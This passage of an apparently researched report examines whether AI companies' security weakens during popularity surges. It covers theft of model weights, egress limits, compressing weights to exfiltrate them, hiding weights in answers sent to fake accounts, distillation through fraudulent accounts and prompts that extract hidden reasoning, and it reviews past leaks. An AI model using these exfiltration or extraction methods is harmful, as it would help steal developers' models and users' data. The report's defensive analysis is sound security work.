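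Some of the other routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A wrong setting or an exposed key, like those that exposed chats at DeepSeek and Moltbook, can also be the first step towards the weights.

### More sites, partners and staff

A company that opens ten new sites to serve users usually makes at least ten more copies of the weights. Each site needs guards, technicians who can repair the machines, and a way to receive the decryption key. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model used only inside a company is probably no easier to steal than one offered to the public, and possibly harder. One likely reason is that fewer machines hold it.

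When a company rents servers from a cloud partner, the partner's engineers control the building and often the software underneath the model. Confidential computing reduces how much the company has to trust them. The chip must prove which software it is running before it receives the key to the weights. It then decrypts them only inside protected memory, which the machine's operator cannot read. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly considered this the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

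*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique still had gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the host computer's processor, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. A company that runs short of computing power may also have to rent older chips that do not support the technique. It should decide in advance which models may run on them, because during a surge the alternative to using them will be to turn paying customers away.

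The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A restricted interface can ease the conflict by letting more people work with the model while only a few can copy the weights. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether an update has made the model worse can send it test questions and read the scores, but has no command that copies the file.

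Large customers sometimes want to run a model on their own machines, which means giving them a copy of the weights. The developer then depends on the customer's security and on every employee to whom the customer gives access.

### How long the weights take to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It can slow a thief because weights are very large files. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) occupies one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. The table compares this model with a compressed copy of it and with a gigabyte of chat logs.

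| Speed of outgoing data | Weights, 1 terabyte | Weights compressed to 144 gigabytes | Chat logs, 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 32 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days | 2.2 hours |

An egress limit gives the company more time to detect a theft, but the theft will still succeed if monitoring misses it. If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes 93 days will succeed less than 1% of the time. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the same theft will succeed 91% of the time.

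Limiting the speed of outbound data does very little to protect chats. At a speed that would make stealing the full weights take nine days, an attacker could copy a gigabyte in 13 minutes, enough for 200,000 conversations of five kilobytes each. The theft may be over before an engineer reads the alarm. To protect user data, a company has to rely on closing off databases, keeping chats out of logs and deleting what it no longer needs.

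### What compression changes

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a thief could shrink the weights before sending them. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, while a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later.

The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry from a short list of standard patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After getting the data out, the thief looks up the patterns, rebuilds an approximate model and trains it for a while to recover its abilities.

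The main test used an open model, Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Version of the model | Bits per parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 56.5% |
| Compressed, then repaired | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| Compressed, then repaired | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Compressed, then repaired | 0.58 | 48.4% |
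| Random weights with the same repair training | | 25.6% |

The repair training used a billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01% of the original training data. Random guessing would score about 25% on the test, so the repair training alone taught the model almost nothing that the test measures, and the thief needs the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The one-byte model in the earlier table is already half the size of a 16-bit one, so compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it only about sevenfold. That reduces 93 days to 13, whereas a 16-fold reduction would give about six.

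A model with 7 billion parameters lost much more, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. However, it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the difference may have little to do with its size. The compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test whether that copy could still answer questions. None of these models has close to a trillion parameters, so a cautious company would set its egress limit as if a thief could shrink the weights at least sevenfold.

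The same researchers tried several defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A hidden mark in the weights was more promising. It recorded when and where a copy was made, took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, though nobody tested it against a thief trying to remove it. The mark cannot prevent theft, but a company with copies at 20 sites could use it to learn which site's copy was stolen.

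### Why more users make the limit weaker

A limit on outbound data has to let answers through to customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 100 million users would receive three terabytes a day. A single limit high enough to serve them all would let an attacker copy out a one-terabyte model in eight hours.

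It is better to limit outgoing data separately for each group of servers that holds a full copy of the weights. A group that answers 100,000 text users has to send only three gigabytes a day, and at that rate an intruder would need 333 days to steal one terabyte of weights. If each user also receives one image a day, the group has to send about 150 gigabytes a day, and the intruder could steal the weights in under a week. An intruder who controls 100 text-only groups could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in a little over three days. So a company that adds groups during a surge should also make sure that no single administrator's account can reach them all.

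A careful thief might hide the weights inside ordinary answers sent to fake accounts. The researchers estimate the time this would take with a simple formula:

days = (size of the weights ÷ compression factor) ÷ (bits sent to each account per day × number of fake accounts × share of each answer that can carry hidden data)

Researchers estimated how long it would take to steal a 3.6-terabyte model through 200,000 fake accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million users, if a tenth of each answer could carry hidden data. With text alone, the theft would take 6,000 days, or about 190 days after 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. If each account received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days. At a service with one million users, the same share would be 2,000 fake accounts, and each theft would take 100 times as long. A surge therefore gives a thief more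 accounts to hide among, even if the company changes no settings.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and barely affected customers, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed the service. Both groups could be right about different services, because a text chatbot sends far less data than a video generator.

During a surge, someone will want to raise the limit on outgoing data because answers are arriving late. Raising it from 1 to 10 megabits a second cuts the time needed to steal the weights from 93 days to nine, even though it looks like a routine capacity change. If hardware enforces the limit, neither an engineer in a hurry nor an intruder with the engineer's password can raise it.

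### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that is working out how a company could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In their first draft, from March 2026, they assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and hardware has to cap how much data leaves it. The draft leaves the cap to each company, which has to work out what limit would make stealing its model take too long. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Only people who have passed the strictest vetting may enter the rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

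The cap does not help if a company must send out nearly as much data as the model contains, so the draft requires other controls in that case. But a company can often send less. It can discard a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave, or send a summary of 1,000 test results instead of the full text.

Keeping each enclave in one building could be a significant constraint, because developers may want to train one model across several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data during training. The draft suggests exchanging updates once a day on physical drives, but calls the idea speculative and asks for better ones.

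A company with a popular chatbot cannot adopt this design as is, because the public must not be able to reach anything on the protected network. The design mainly suits a developer that uses its most capable models for its own research. The task force also wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is fast for a secure building but much slower than a surge in popularity.

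### Protecting research ideas

A competitor that learns how a model was trained may be able to build a similar one without stealing its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to training methods and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can save a competitor years of work.

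Ideas are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can pass them on in a conversation or a conference talk. Limiting how fast data can leave the network is useless for protecting ideas, since a ten-kilobyte description of a training method takes less than a tenth of a second to send even at 1 megabit a second. The experts in this study rated attacks that rely on bribery, careless talk and similar human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

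The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two lowest security levels, this takes little more than good security habits. The third adds formal rules about which information is sensitive and a programme for detecting disloyal staff. At the two highest, a company may have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations, which would make it a much less attractive place to work. A company that doubles its research staff in a year must also explain its methods to, or withhold them from, twice as many people.

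### What outsiders have obtained so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. No theft of a frontier developer's complete weights appears to have become public in the year since. The nearest case is the Fireworks breach of October 2026, in which intruders reportedly took incomplete weights belonging to some customers. The outsiders who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in April could use the model but did not get its weights.

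This record is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public. A victim may not know about the theft, or may prefer not to announce it.

Weights have leaked through people who were allowed to have them. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly confirmed who it was, but the most likely source is one of the approved recipients. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The compressed copy carried a watermark, which may have helped the company trace it.

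An egress limit on Meta's or Mistral's own servers would not have prevented these leaks, because both companies had deliberately sent the files out. Neither leak seems to have resulted from a sudden rise in users, but both give a growing company reason to hesitate before letting customers run a closed model themselves.

In early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became famous, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had taken details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that no customer or partner information was involved. It believed the intruder was a private individual and did not inform the FBI.

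The timing is consistent with fame attracting attackers, though the report did not establish a motive. The case also illustrates the difference between ideas and weights. Hundreds of people can read and search a staff forum, which makes it useful but also means that one stolen login can reveal a great deal.

### Companies that publish their weights

DeepSeek does not need to protect R1's weights from theft, since anyone can download them. This helps a small company during a surge because it can rent servers almost anywhere without worrying that the hosting provider will copy the model, and it can devote its limited security effort to other things.

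When a company publishes a model's weights, its users' chats still need the same protection. Publishing also creates a small new problem, because people may download altered copies from impostors. The company may still have other models to protect, such as the one it is training.

### What developers promise

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and disloyal staff, while others have made no public security commitment. The report adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

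Anthropic gave more detail than most when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data from the systems that hold weights and a rule that two people must approve access to them. These measures were aimed at sophisticated attackers other than states, and the company's policy did not cover sophisticated insiders. That is somewhat less than SL3, which covers insiders as well. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

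*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, taken mostly from older high-risk industries such as aviation. The scores were low, with a median of 18% and a range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, of which weight security is only a part, and they reflect what companies wrote. A developer could protect its weights well and publish little about it, or the reverse. The study also found that many commitments contained phrases such as "as appropriate", so outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken them.

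### California, the EU and the White House

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks. It must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against theft. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, but this requirement covers a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

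The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, and must report a serious security breach involving the model, such as a theft of weights, within five days. The code sensibly exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

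Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they know which standards to apply.

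The methods for such audits are also unfinished. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what AI security most needed. Ways to audit AI companies ranked seventh in importance, behind confidential computing (fourth) and just ahead of a tamper-proof device for holding weights. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. Still, an audit that tests whether someone can get weights past the egress limit would be much stronger evidence than any company's description of its own defences.

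### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The owner loses out when a rival distills its model in violation of its terms, usually through accounts in false names.

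In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, which, spread evenly over three months, would be about seven a day and look like the activity of an ordinary keen user. AI News reported that one network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with normal customers' requests.

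The US government took up the complaint in an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint warning that named the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The six had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. They also used prompts designed to make a model write out reasoning that its owner hides.

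The agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024, before its surge. They said its $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained in this way, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If so, the figure that helped make DeepSeek famous was too low, though nobody has published a corrected one.

China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and common technique. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. Outsiders cannot easily check the numbers because the American developers hold the account records, and those developers compete with the companies they accuse. But the accusations come from several sources. As early as 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large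 amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

A company loses less when someone copies its model by training another on its answers than when someone steals the weights. Models trained only on another model's answers usually perform significantly worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note. The owner can also stop the copying by closing the accounts involved, whereas stolen weights keep working. An egress limit cannot prevent this kind of copying, because the company sells those answers.

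Open sign-up makes this kind of copying easier, and a surge makes it harder to notice. More than 100 million people joined ChatGPT in one week, an average of about 14 million a day. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts at Anthropic would have been less than 0.2% of one day's sign-ups at that rate. Strict identity checks would catch more fraudulent accounts but would also drive away real users just when most people want to join. A company can instead let everyone try the product and require stronger proof of identity only for heavy use.

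A company can also look for accounts that share a payment card or take turns sending the same kinds of questions. eSecurity Planet warns that large business customers can produce similar patterns, so volume alone proves little. The agencies suggest secretly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That would spoil the copied data, but The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Such mistakes would be especially likely during a surge, when the company knows least about its newest users. Slowing a suspicious account down and telling its owner why does less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

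## What the incidents do and do not show

The evidence that surges in popularity cause security failures is weaker than the number of incidents suggests. So is the evidence that a company that leaks chats or internal files probably guards its model weights badly too. Outsiders seldom see how a company protects its weights, so they tend to judge its security by the failures that reach the news, and those who do usually assume both claims are true.

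### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Surge | Fault began | Found | Finder | Cause | Exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Early 2020 | False encryption claims by 2016; Chinese servers in February 2020 | Spring 2020 | Reporters and researchers | Old design choices; capacity added in a hurry | Meetings; data sent to Facebook | 90 days, longer for some faults |
| ChatGPT mix-up | From November 2022 | Library flaw earlier; server change on 20 March 2023 | 20 March 2023 | Apparently users | Cancelled requests on shared connections | Chat titles, payment details | Same day |
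| DeepSeek database | January 2025 | Unknown; oldest log entry 6 January | Late January 2025 | Wiz | Database without a password | Chats, API keys | Half an hour after the report |
| Grok shared chats | None known | By January 2025 | January 2025; in the news that August | X users, then Forbes | Share pages open to search engines | Roughly 300,000 chats or more | Unknown |
| Moltbook | From 28 January 2026 | Probably at launch, 28 January | By 31 January 2026 | Wiz; Jameson O'Reilly | No access rules on tables | 1.5 million tokens, private messages | Just over three hours |
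| Anthropic's website files | From late February 2026 | Unknown | 26 March 2026 | Fortune | Uploads public by default | Nearly 3,000 files | Same day |
| Claude Code | From late February 2026 | 31 March 2026; similar leak in February 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Chaofan Shou | Source map in a release | 512,000 lines of code | Version withdrawn, but copies remain |
| Mythos | From late February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | Bloomberg | Contractor's access, guessed address | Use of the model | Unknown |

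Outsiders found or first publicised every fault in the table. This is poor evidence that the companies' staff were careless, because faults that staff find and fix themselves seldom reach the press.

Deciding whether a surge caused a fault requires knowing when the fault began, and the table is least reliable on those dates. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when its database became exposed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when its website files did. Grok's chats appeared in Google's search results with no known surge, and Moltbook probably lacked its access rules before it had any users. Four of the incidents include something that clearly began during a surge: Zoom's use of Chinese servers, OpenAI's server change, the Claude Code release and the access to Mythos. Even in these cases the timing alone proves little, since Anthropic had made much the same mistake with Claude Code a year before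 its surge.

### Four explanations

Failures could cluster around surges for at least four reasons, and each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Best example | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried changes create faults | Faults begin after the surge does | Zoom's Chinese servers | Grok's share pages |
| Attackers come for a bigger prize | More attacks and break-ins soon after a company becomes famous | The floods of traffic against DeepSeek | Anthropic's website files, which needed no break-in |
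| Attention reveals faults already there | Faults older than the surge, found during it | Zoom's encryption claims | The ChatGPT server change |
| Reporters cover only famous firms | Similar faults at little-known firms, with less coverage | 302.ai, described below | The attacks on DeepSeek, which security firms measured directly |

The case that hurried changes cause these failures depends heavily on Zoom, whose chief executive said that the company had added capacity in a rush and skipped one of its usual limits. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its servers at 1 a.m. on 20 March 2023. A company can also make this kind of mistake without a surge. WotNot, a little-known firm whose customers build chatbots, left 346,381 files, including passports and medical records, open to anyone, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*. WotNot said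 it had changed the storage settings for a particular use and had not properly checked who could then open the files (Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*). Surges probably make such changes more common, but none of the incidents shows by how much.

Popularity clearly attracts attackers. The floods of traffic against DeepSeek intensified within days of its rise, and someone uploaded fake DeepSeek packages in the same week. These attacks disrupted the service or deceived its users, but nobody has linked them to the open database. The group that used Mythos did gain unauthorized access, but its members collect information about unreleased models, so they would probably have wanted this one even if Claude had not just reached first place in the App Store.

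Wiz's discovery of DeepSeek's open database is direct evidence that attention reveals existing faults. Wiz researchers decided to examine DeepSeek as the company "made waves", and they found the database within minutes. If DeepSeek had stayed obscure, the database might have stayed open for months without anyone reporting it, so the timing of the discovery reflects when Wiz chose to look.

The role of reporters is easiest to see by comparing DeepSeek's exposure, which people remember, with the much larger one at Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media reported that an independent researcher who goes by Harry found he could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million of the app's users, compared with somewhat over a million log entries in DeepSeek's table. Chat & Ask AI had more than 50 million users, and the messages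 reportedly included requests for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

### How attention distorts the count

Even if surges had no effect on security, the public record could make them look dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 AI companies, 20 of them in a surge, and 10% of each group has an open database. If researchers examine all 20 companies in a surge but only one in 50 of the others, they will find about two open databases in each group, and companies in a surge will account for about half of the known cases despite being 2% of all companies.

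| | In a surge | Not in a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20 | 980 |
| With an open database | 2 | 98 |
| Examined by researchers | 20 | about 20 |
| Open databases found | 2 | about 2 |
| Found, as a share of all companies in the group | 10% | 0.2% |

Dividing the known cases by the number of companies examined gives a 10% rate of open databases, both for companies that had a surge and for those that did not. Counting only the known cases would make an open database seem 50 times as likely with a surge. Researchers seldom publish the number of companies they examined, because a company with nothing wrong is not newsworthy.

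Companies can also fail to notice their own breaches. Moore's test with fake credentials revealed intruders at three providers, none of which had known about them, and the earliest intrusion went back to mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Until Dragos published its findings on 19 November, a list of breaches based on company announcements would have missed these intrusions, for up to four months. A test like this is better evidence than press reports because it does not depend on a company being in the news, though Dragos chose widely used services.

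### Exposures without a known surge

302.ai sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage on Microsoft's cloud. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses, and more than 26,000 compressed files of conversations and attachments. Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai.

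Images, video and audio made up about 22.3 of the total 22.72 terabytes. The chat logs were less than 1% of the files but were probably the most sensitive part, so neither the number of files nor their size is a good measure of harm.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and the researchers found no sign that criminals had copied the data. They thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not establish how it had happened. The reports do not mention a sudden rise in 302.ai's popularity. The fault closely resembles those at DeepSeek and Moltbook, which also stored private data where anyone could reach it.

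Vyro AI, whose apps have more than 150 million claimed downloads, left a database of live logs exposed, including users' prompts and the tokens that keep them logged in. Search engines had listed the database as early as February, so it may have been open for months before researchers reported it (Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*). Even an app this large can evidently expose data for a long time before anyone reports it.

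Unlike most such discoveries, Harry's work on Chat & Ask AI also produced a rate. After finding the fault, a wrong setting in Google's Firebase app-building service, he built a tool to check other apps for it. The tool found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. If he picked apps that seemed likely to have the fault, the rate for all apps would be lower. Still, it would be very surprising if more than a few of the 103 were surging in popularity.

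Fame may even lead a company to fix an exposure sooner. WotNot took more than two months to secure its storage after researchers first alerted it, whereas DeepSeek took half an hour. But Codeway, the developer of Chat & Ask AI, fixed all its apps within hours, so a company does not need to be in the news to act quickly.

### Leaked secrets at leading AI companies

In 2025 Wiz searched for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz verified at least one leaked credential at 65% of the remaining companies, according to its *Exposure Report*.

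Besides the companies' main pages, Wiz searched old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and the personal accounts of employees. It looked for employees partly among the accounts that followed each company and through activity on related sites. Wiz found a leaked credential even at a company with no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub. A quick scan would therefore have given a figure lower than 65%.

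A company can have a fairly large public presence without a leak. Wiz found no leak at a company with 60 public projects and 28 members, and thought the firm probably managed its credentials well. Wiz concluded that leaks are "not an inevitable artifact of scale", though one company is weak evidence of how size affects the risk.

SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reports that the researchers also concluded that rapid AI development can easily outpace security controls. That may be true, but their study did not test it, because they did not compare fast-growing companies with slow ones, or AI companies with other software firms searched just as thoroughly. Many firms on the Forbes list were presumably growing fast, so the study does not provide a clean baseline for companies outside surges either. It does show that leaked credentials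 are common at well-known AI companies, most of which were not in the news for a security failure at the time.

### What hospital mergers suggest

The closest study of breaches during a disruptive period is Clement (2023), *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, which examined US hospital mergers from 2010 to 2022. Merging hospitals are a useful comparison because they also attract publicity and have to change their computer systems quickly. US law requires hospitals to report data breaches, so the data depend less on which breaches journalists choose to cover.

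Clement studied hospitals in the year before and the year after their mergers closed, and compared them with hospitals whose own mergers would close at least two years later. This comparison is sensible because hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do. The chance of a breach was about 6% for the merging hospitals and 3% for the comparison group.

| Chance of a hacking breach | Comparison group | Merging hospitals |
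|---|---|---|
| Year before the deal closed | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Year after the deal closed | 0.38% | 1.19% |

The two hospitals do not start combining their computer systems before a deal closes, so clashes between those systems cannot explain the first year's increase. Clement attributes it to publicity, from which criminals learn that a hospital exists, who is buying it and what it may be worth. Google search data suggested that the news typically became public about a year before closing. In the statistical model, the estimated effect of publicity is 1.98 percentage points, and the later effect of combining systems is 1.62.

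Breaches caused by the hospitals' own staff rose by around 30%, but the results varied so much that the increase could be due to chance. Hospitals with better management resources, such as those in deals with a publicly traded company, had a smaller increase in breaches, which fits the idea that preparation helps.

The study makes it more plausible that fame attracts attackers to AI companies and that hurried changes create openings for them. But the coming merger might also help attackers by distracting staff before the systems change. Mergers take years to negotiate, whereas DeepSeek's surge took days. Hospitals are also unusually good targets for extortion because they cannot stop treating patients. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect at AI companies, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

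### The missing comparison group

Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI companies. It would need to compare companies that became famous with others of similar age and size, with similar products, that did not. Researchers would have to test all of them in the same way and at the same times, beginning before any surge. A monthly scan of several hundred companies for open databases would provide much of this evidence, because it would record roughly when each fault appeared. Researchers could also check whether a company's security was worse during its surge than a month earlier.

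The study would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of ordinary companies develop a new exposure in a given month and that a surge doubles this to 10%. With 20 companies in each group, researchers would expect one exposure among the ordinary companies and two among those with surges, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, they would need about 430 companies in each group. There may not be that many surges in several years. If a surge increased the rate fivefold, as the hospital mergers roughly did for hacking, about 50 companies in each group would be enough.

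Until someone does this, the claim that surges cause failures is plausible but unproven. The mechanism is clear, Zoom described it in its own case, and the hospital study is consistent with it. But much of the apparent pattern among AI companies could come from where researchers and reporters look. Of the four explanations, the incidents best support the idea that attention reveals older faults.

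### Why a leak might predict weak protection of weights

The claim about weights depends on what the public and research systems have in common. The same chief executive sets the budget for both. If managers promote people who release features quickly and are impatient with those who delay releases, research staff will notice. At a small company, the same few engineers may also look after all the systems.

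Leaked credentials provide a more direct link between ordinary security failures and the assets that are supposed to have special protection. At one unnamed company in its study, Wiz found a token in a deleted copy of a project that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Many of those models may have been minor experiments. Wiz also found employees' keys that exposed the training data for many private models.

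Suppliers can connect the two sides as well. Greig reported that in the second Fireworks breach, criminals used a cloud provider to reach the company's development machines and reportedly took incomplete weights belonging to some customers. Developers may also share a supplier. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at three developers involved one testing firm. A weakness there could affect several companies at once, however good their own defences are.

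Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or research secrets. He said managers told him that security was their top priority, but that when it required serious resources or a trade-off, "security was not prioritized". He later sent the memo to board members and received a formal warning for it.

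OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had told him that the memo was a major reason. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), OpenAI said his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. In the fuller statement that Cyber Daily published, the company said those claims included his description of its security and of the 2023 break-in, which it said it had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

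The two accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner described a major security incident a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already an employee. OpenAI's reply concerned an incident from before he joined. Both accounts could be accurate if they refer to different incidents, but neither makes this clear.

His criticism is more relevant to model weights than a website leak would be, because he was writing about weights. But it is one person's account of a company that dismissed him, and outsiders cannot check it without the memo. OpenAI also has an interest in disputing it. Matt Knight, then its head of security, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board by July 2024, when the press reported the 2023 break-in. The criticism is therefore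 some evidence that protection was poor in 2023, but much weaker evidence about the company now.

### Why it might not

Public systems and research systems serve different purposes and often have different protections. A marketing employee who uploads a banner to a website has no reason to hold a credential for the machines that store model weights. If the company has separated the systems properly, that employee's mistakes on the website don't make the weights easier to steal. The exposure of Anthropic's website files is evidence of a poor default in a publishing tool and a failure to check it, but it shows very little about who can copy a model.

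The intruder who broke into OpenAI in 2023 apparently obtained research ideas but not model weights. The group that used Mythos through a supplier did not obtain its weights either. Two cases cannot establish that keeping weights separate usually protects them, especially since the public might never hear of a failure.

A company's website might also leak data because the company has assigned its best security staff elsewhere. A frontier developer with ten good engineers could sensibly assign eight to protecting its model weights and two to everything else. Its sharing pages would then have more faults than those of a company that divided its staff evenly, but its weights would be safer. In that case, a website leak would be evidence that the weights are better protected, which is the opposite of what people expect.

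Two faults can also become public together without sharing a cause. In the week that the 2023 break-in became public, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had patched an app to encrypt stored conversations. The app ran on users' devices, while the break-in involved staff systems. Neither fault would have helped anyone exploit the other, though someone reading both stories that week could easily have taken them for a single failing.

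### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much one leak should change an estimate. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's weight security is weak. The observer also believes that 80% of companies with weak weight security, and 55% of those with strong weight security, have some kind of public leak within a few years.

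Among 1,000 such companies, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Weak weight security | Strong weight security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a leak | 240 | 385 | 625 |
| Has no leak | 60 | 315 | 375 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 625 companies with a leak, 240 are weak, which is about 38%. One leak therefore raises the estimated chance that a company is weak from 30% to 38%. Most of the companies with a leak are strong, because there are more strong companies overall and over half of them leak.

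The estimate would remain modest even if every weak company leaked. Wiz found leaked credentials at 65% of the companies it studied. At that rate, 650 of the 1,000 companies would leak. If those included all 300 weak ones, the estimate would rise to 300 out of 650, or 46%, which is the highest it can go from a starting estimate of 30%.

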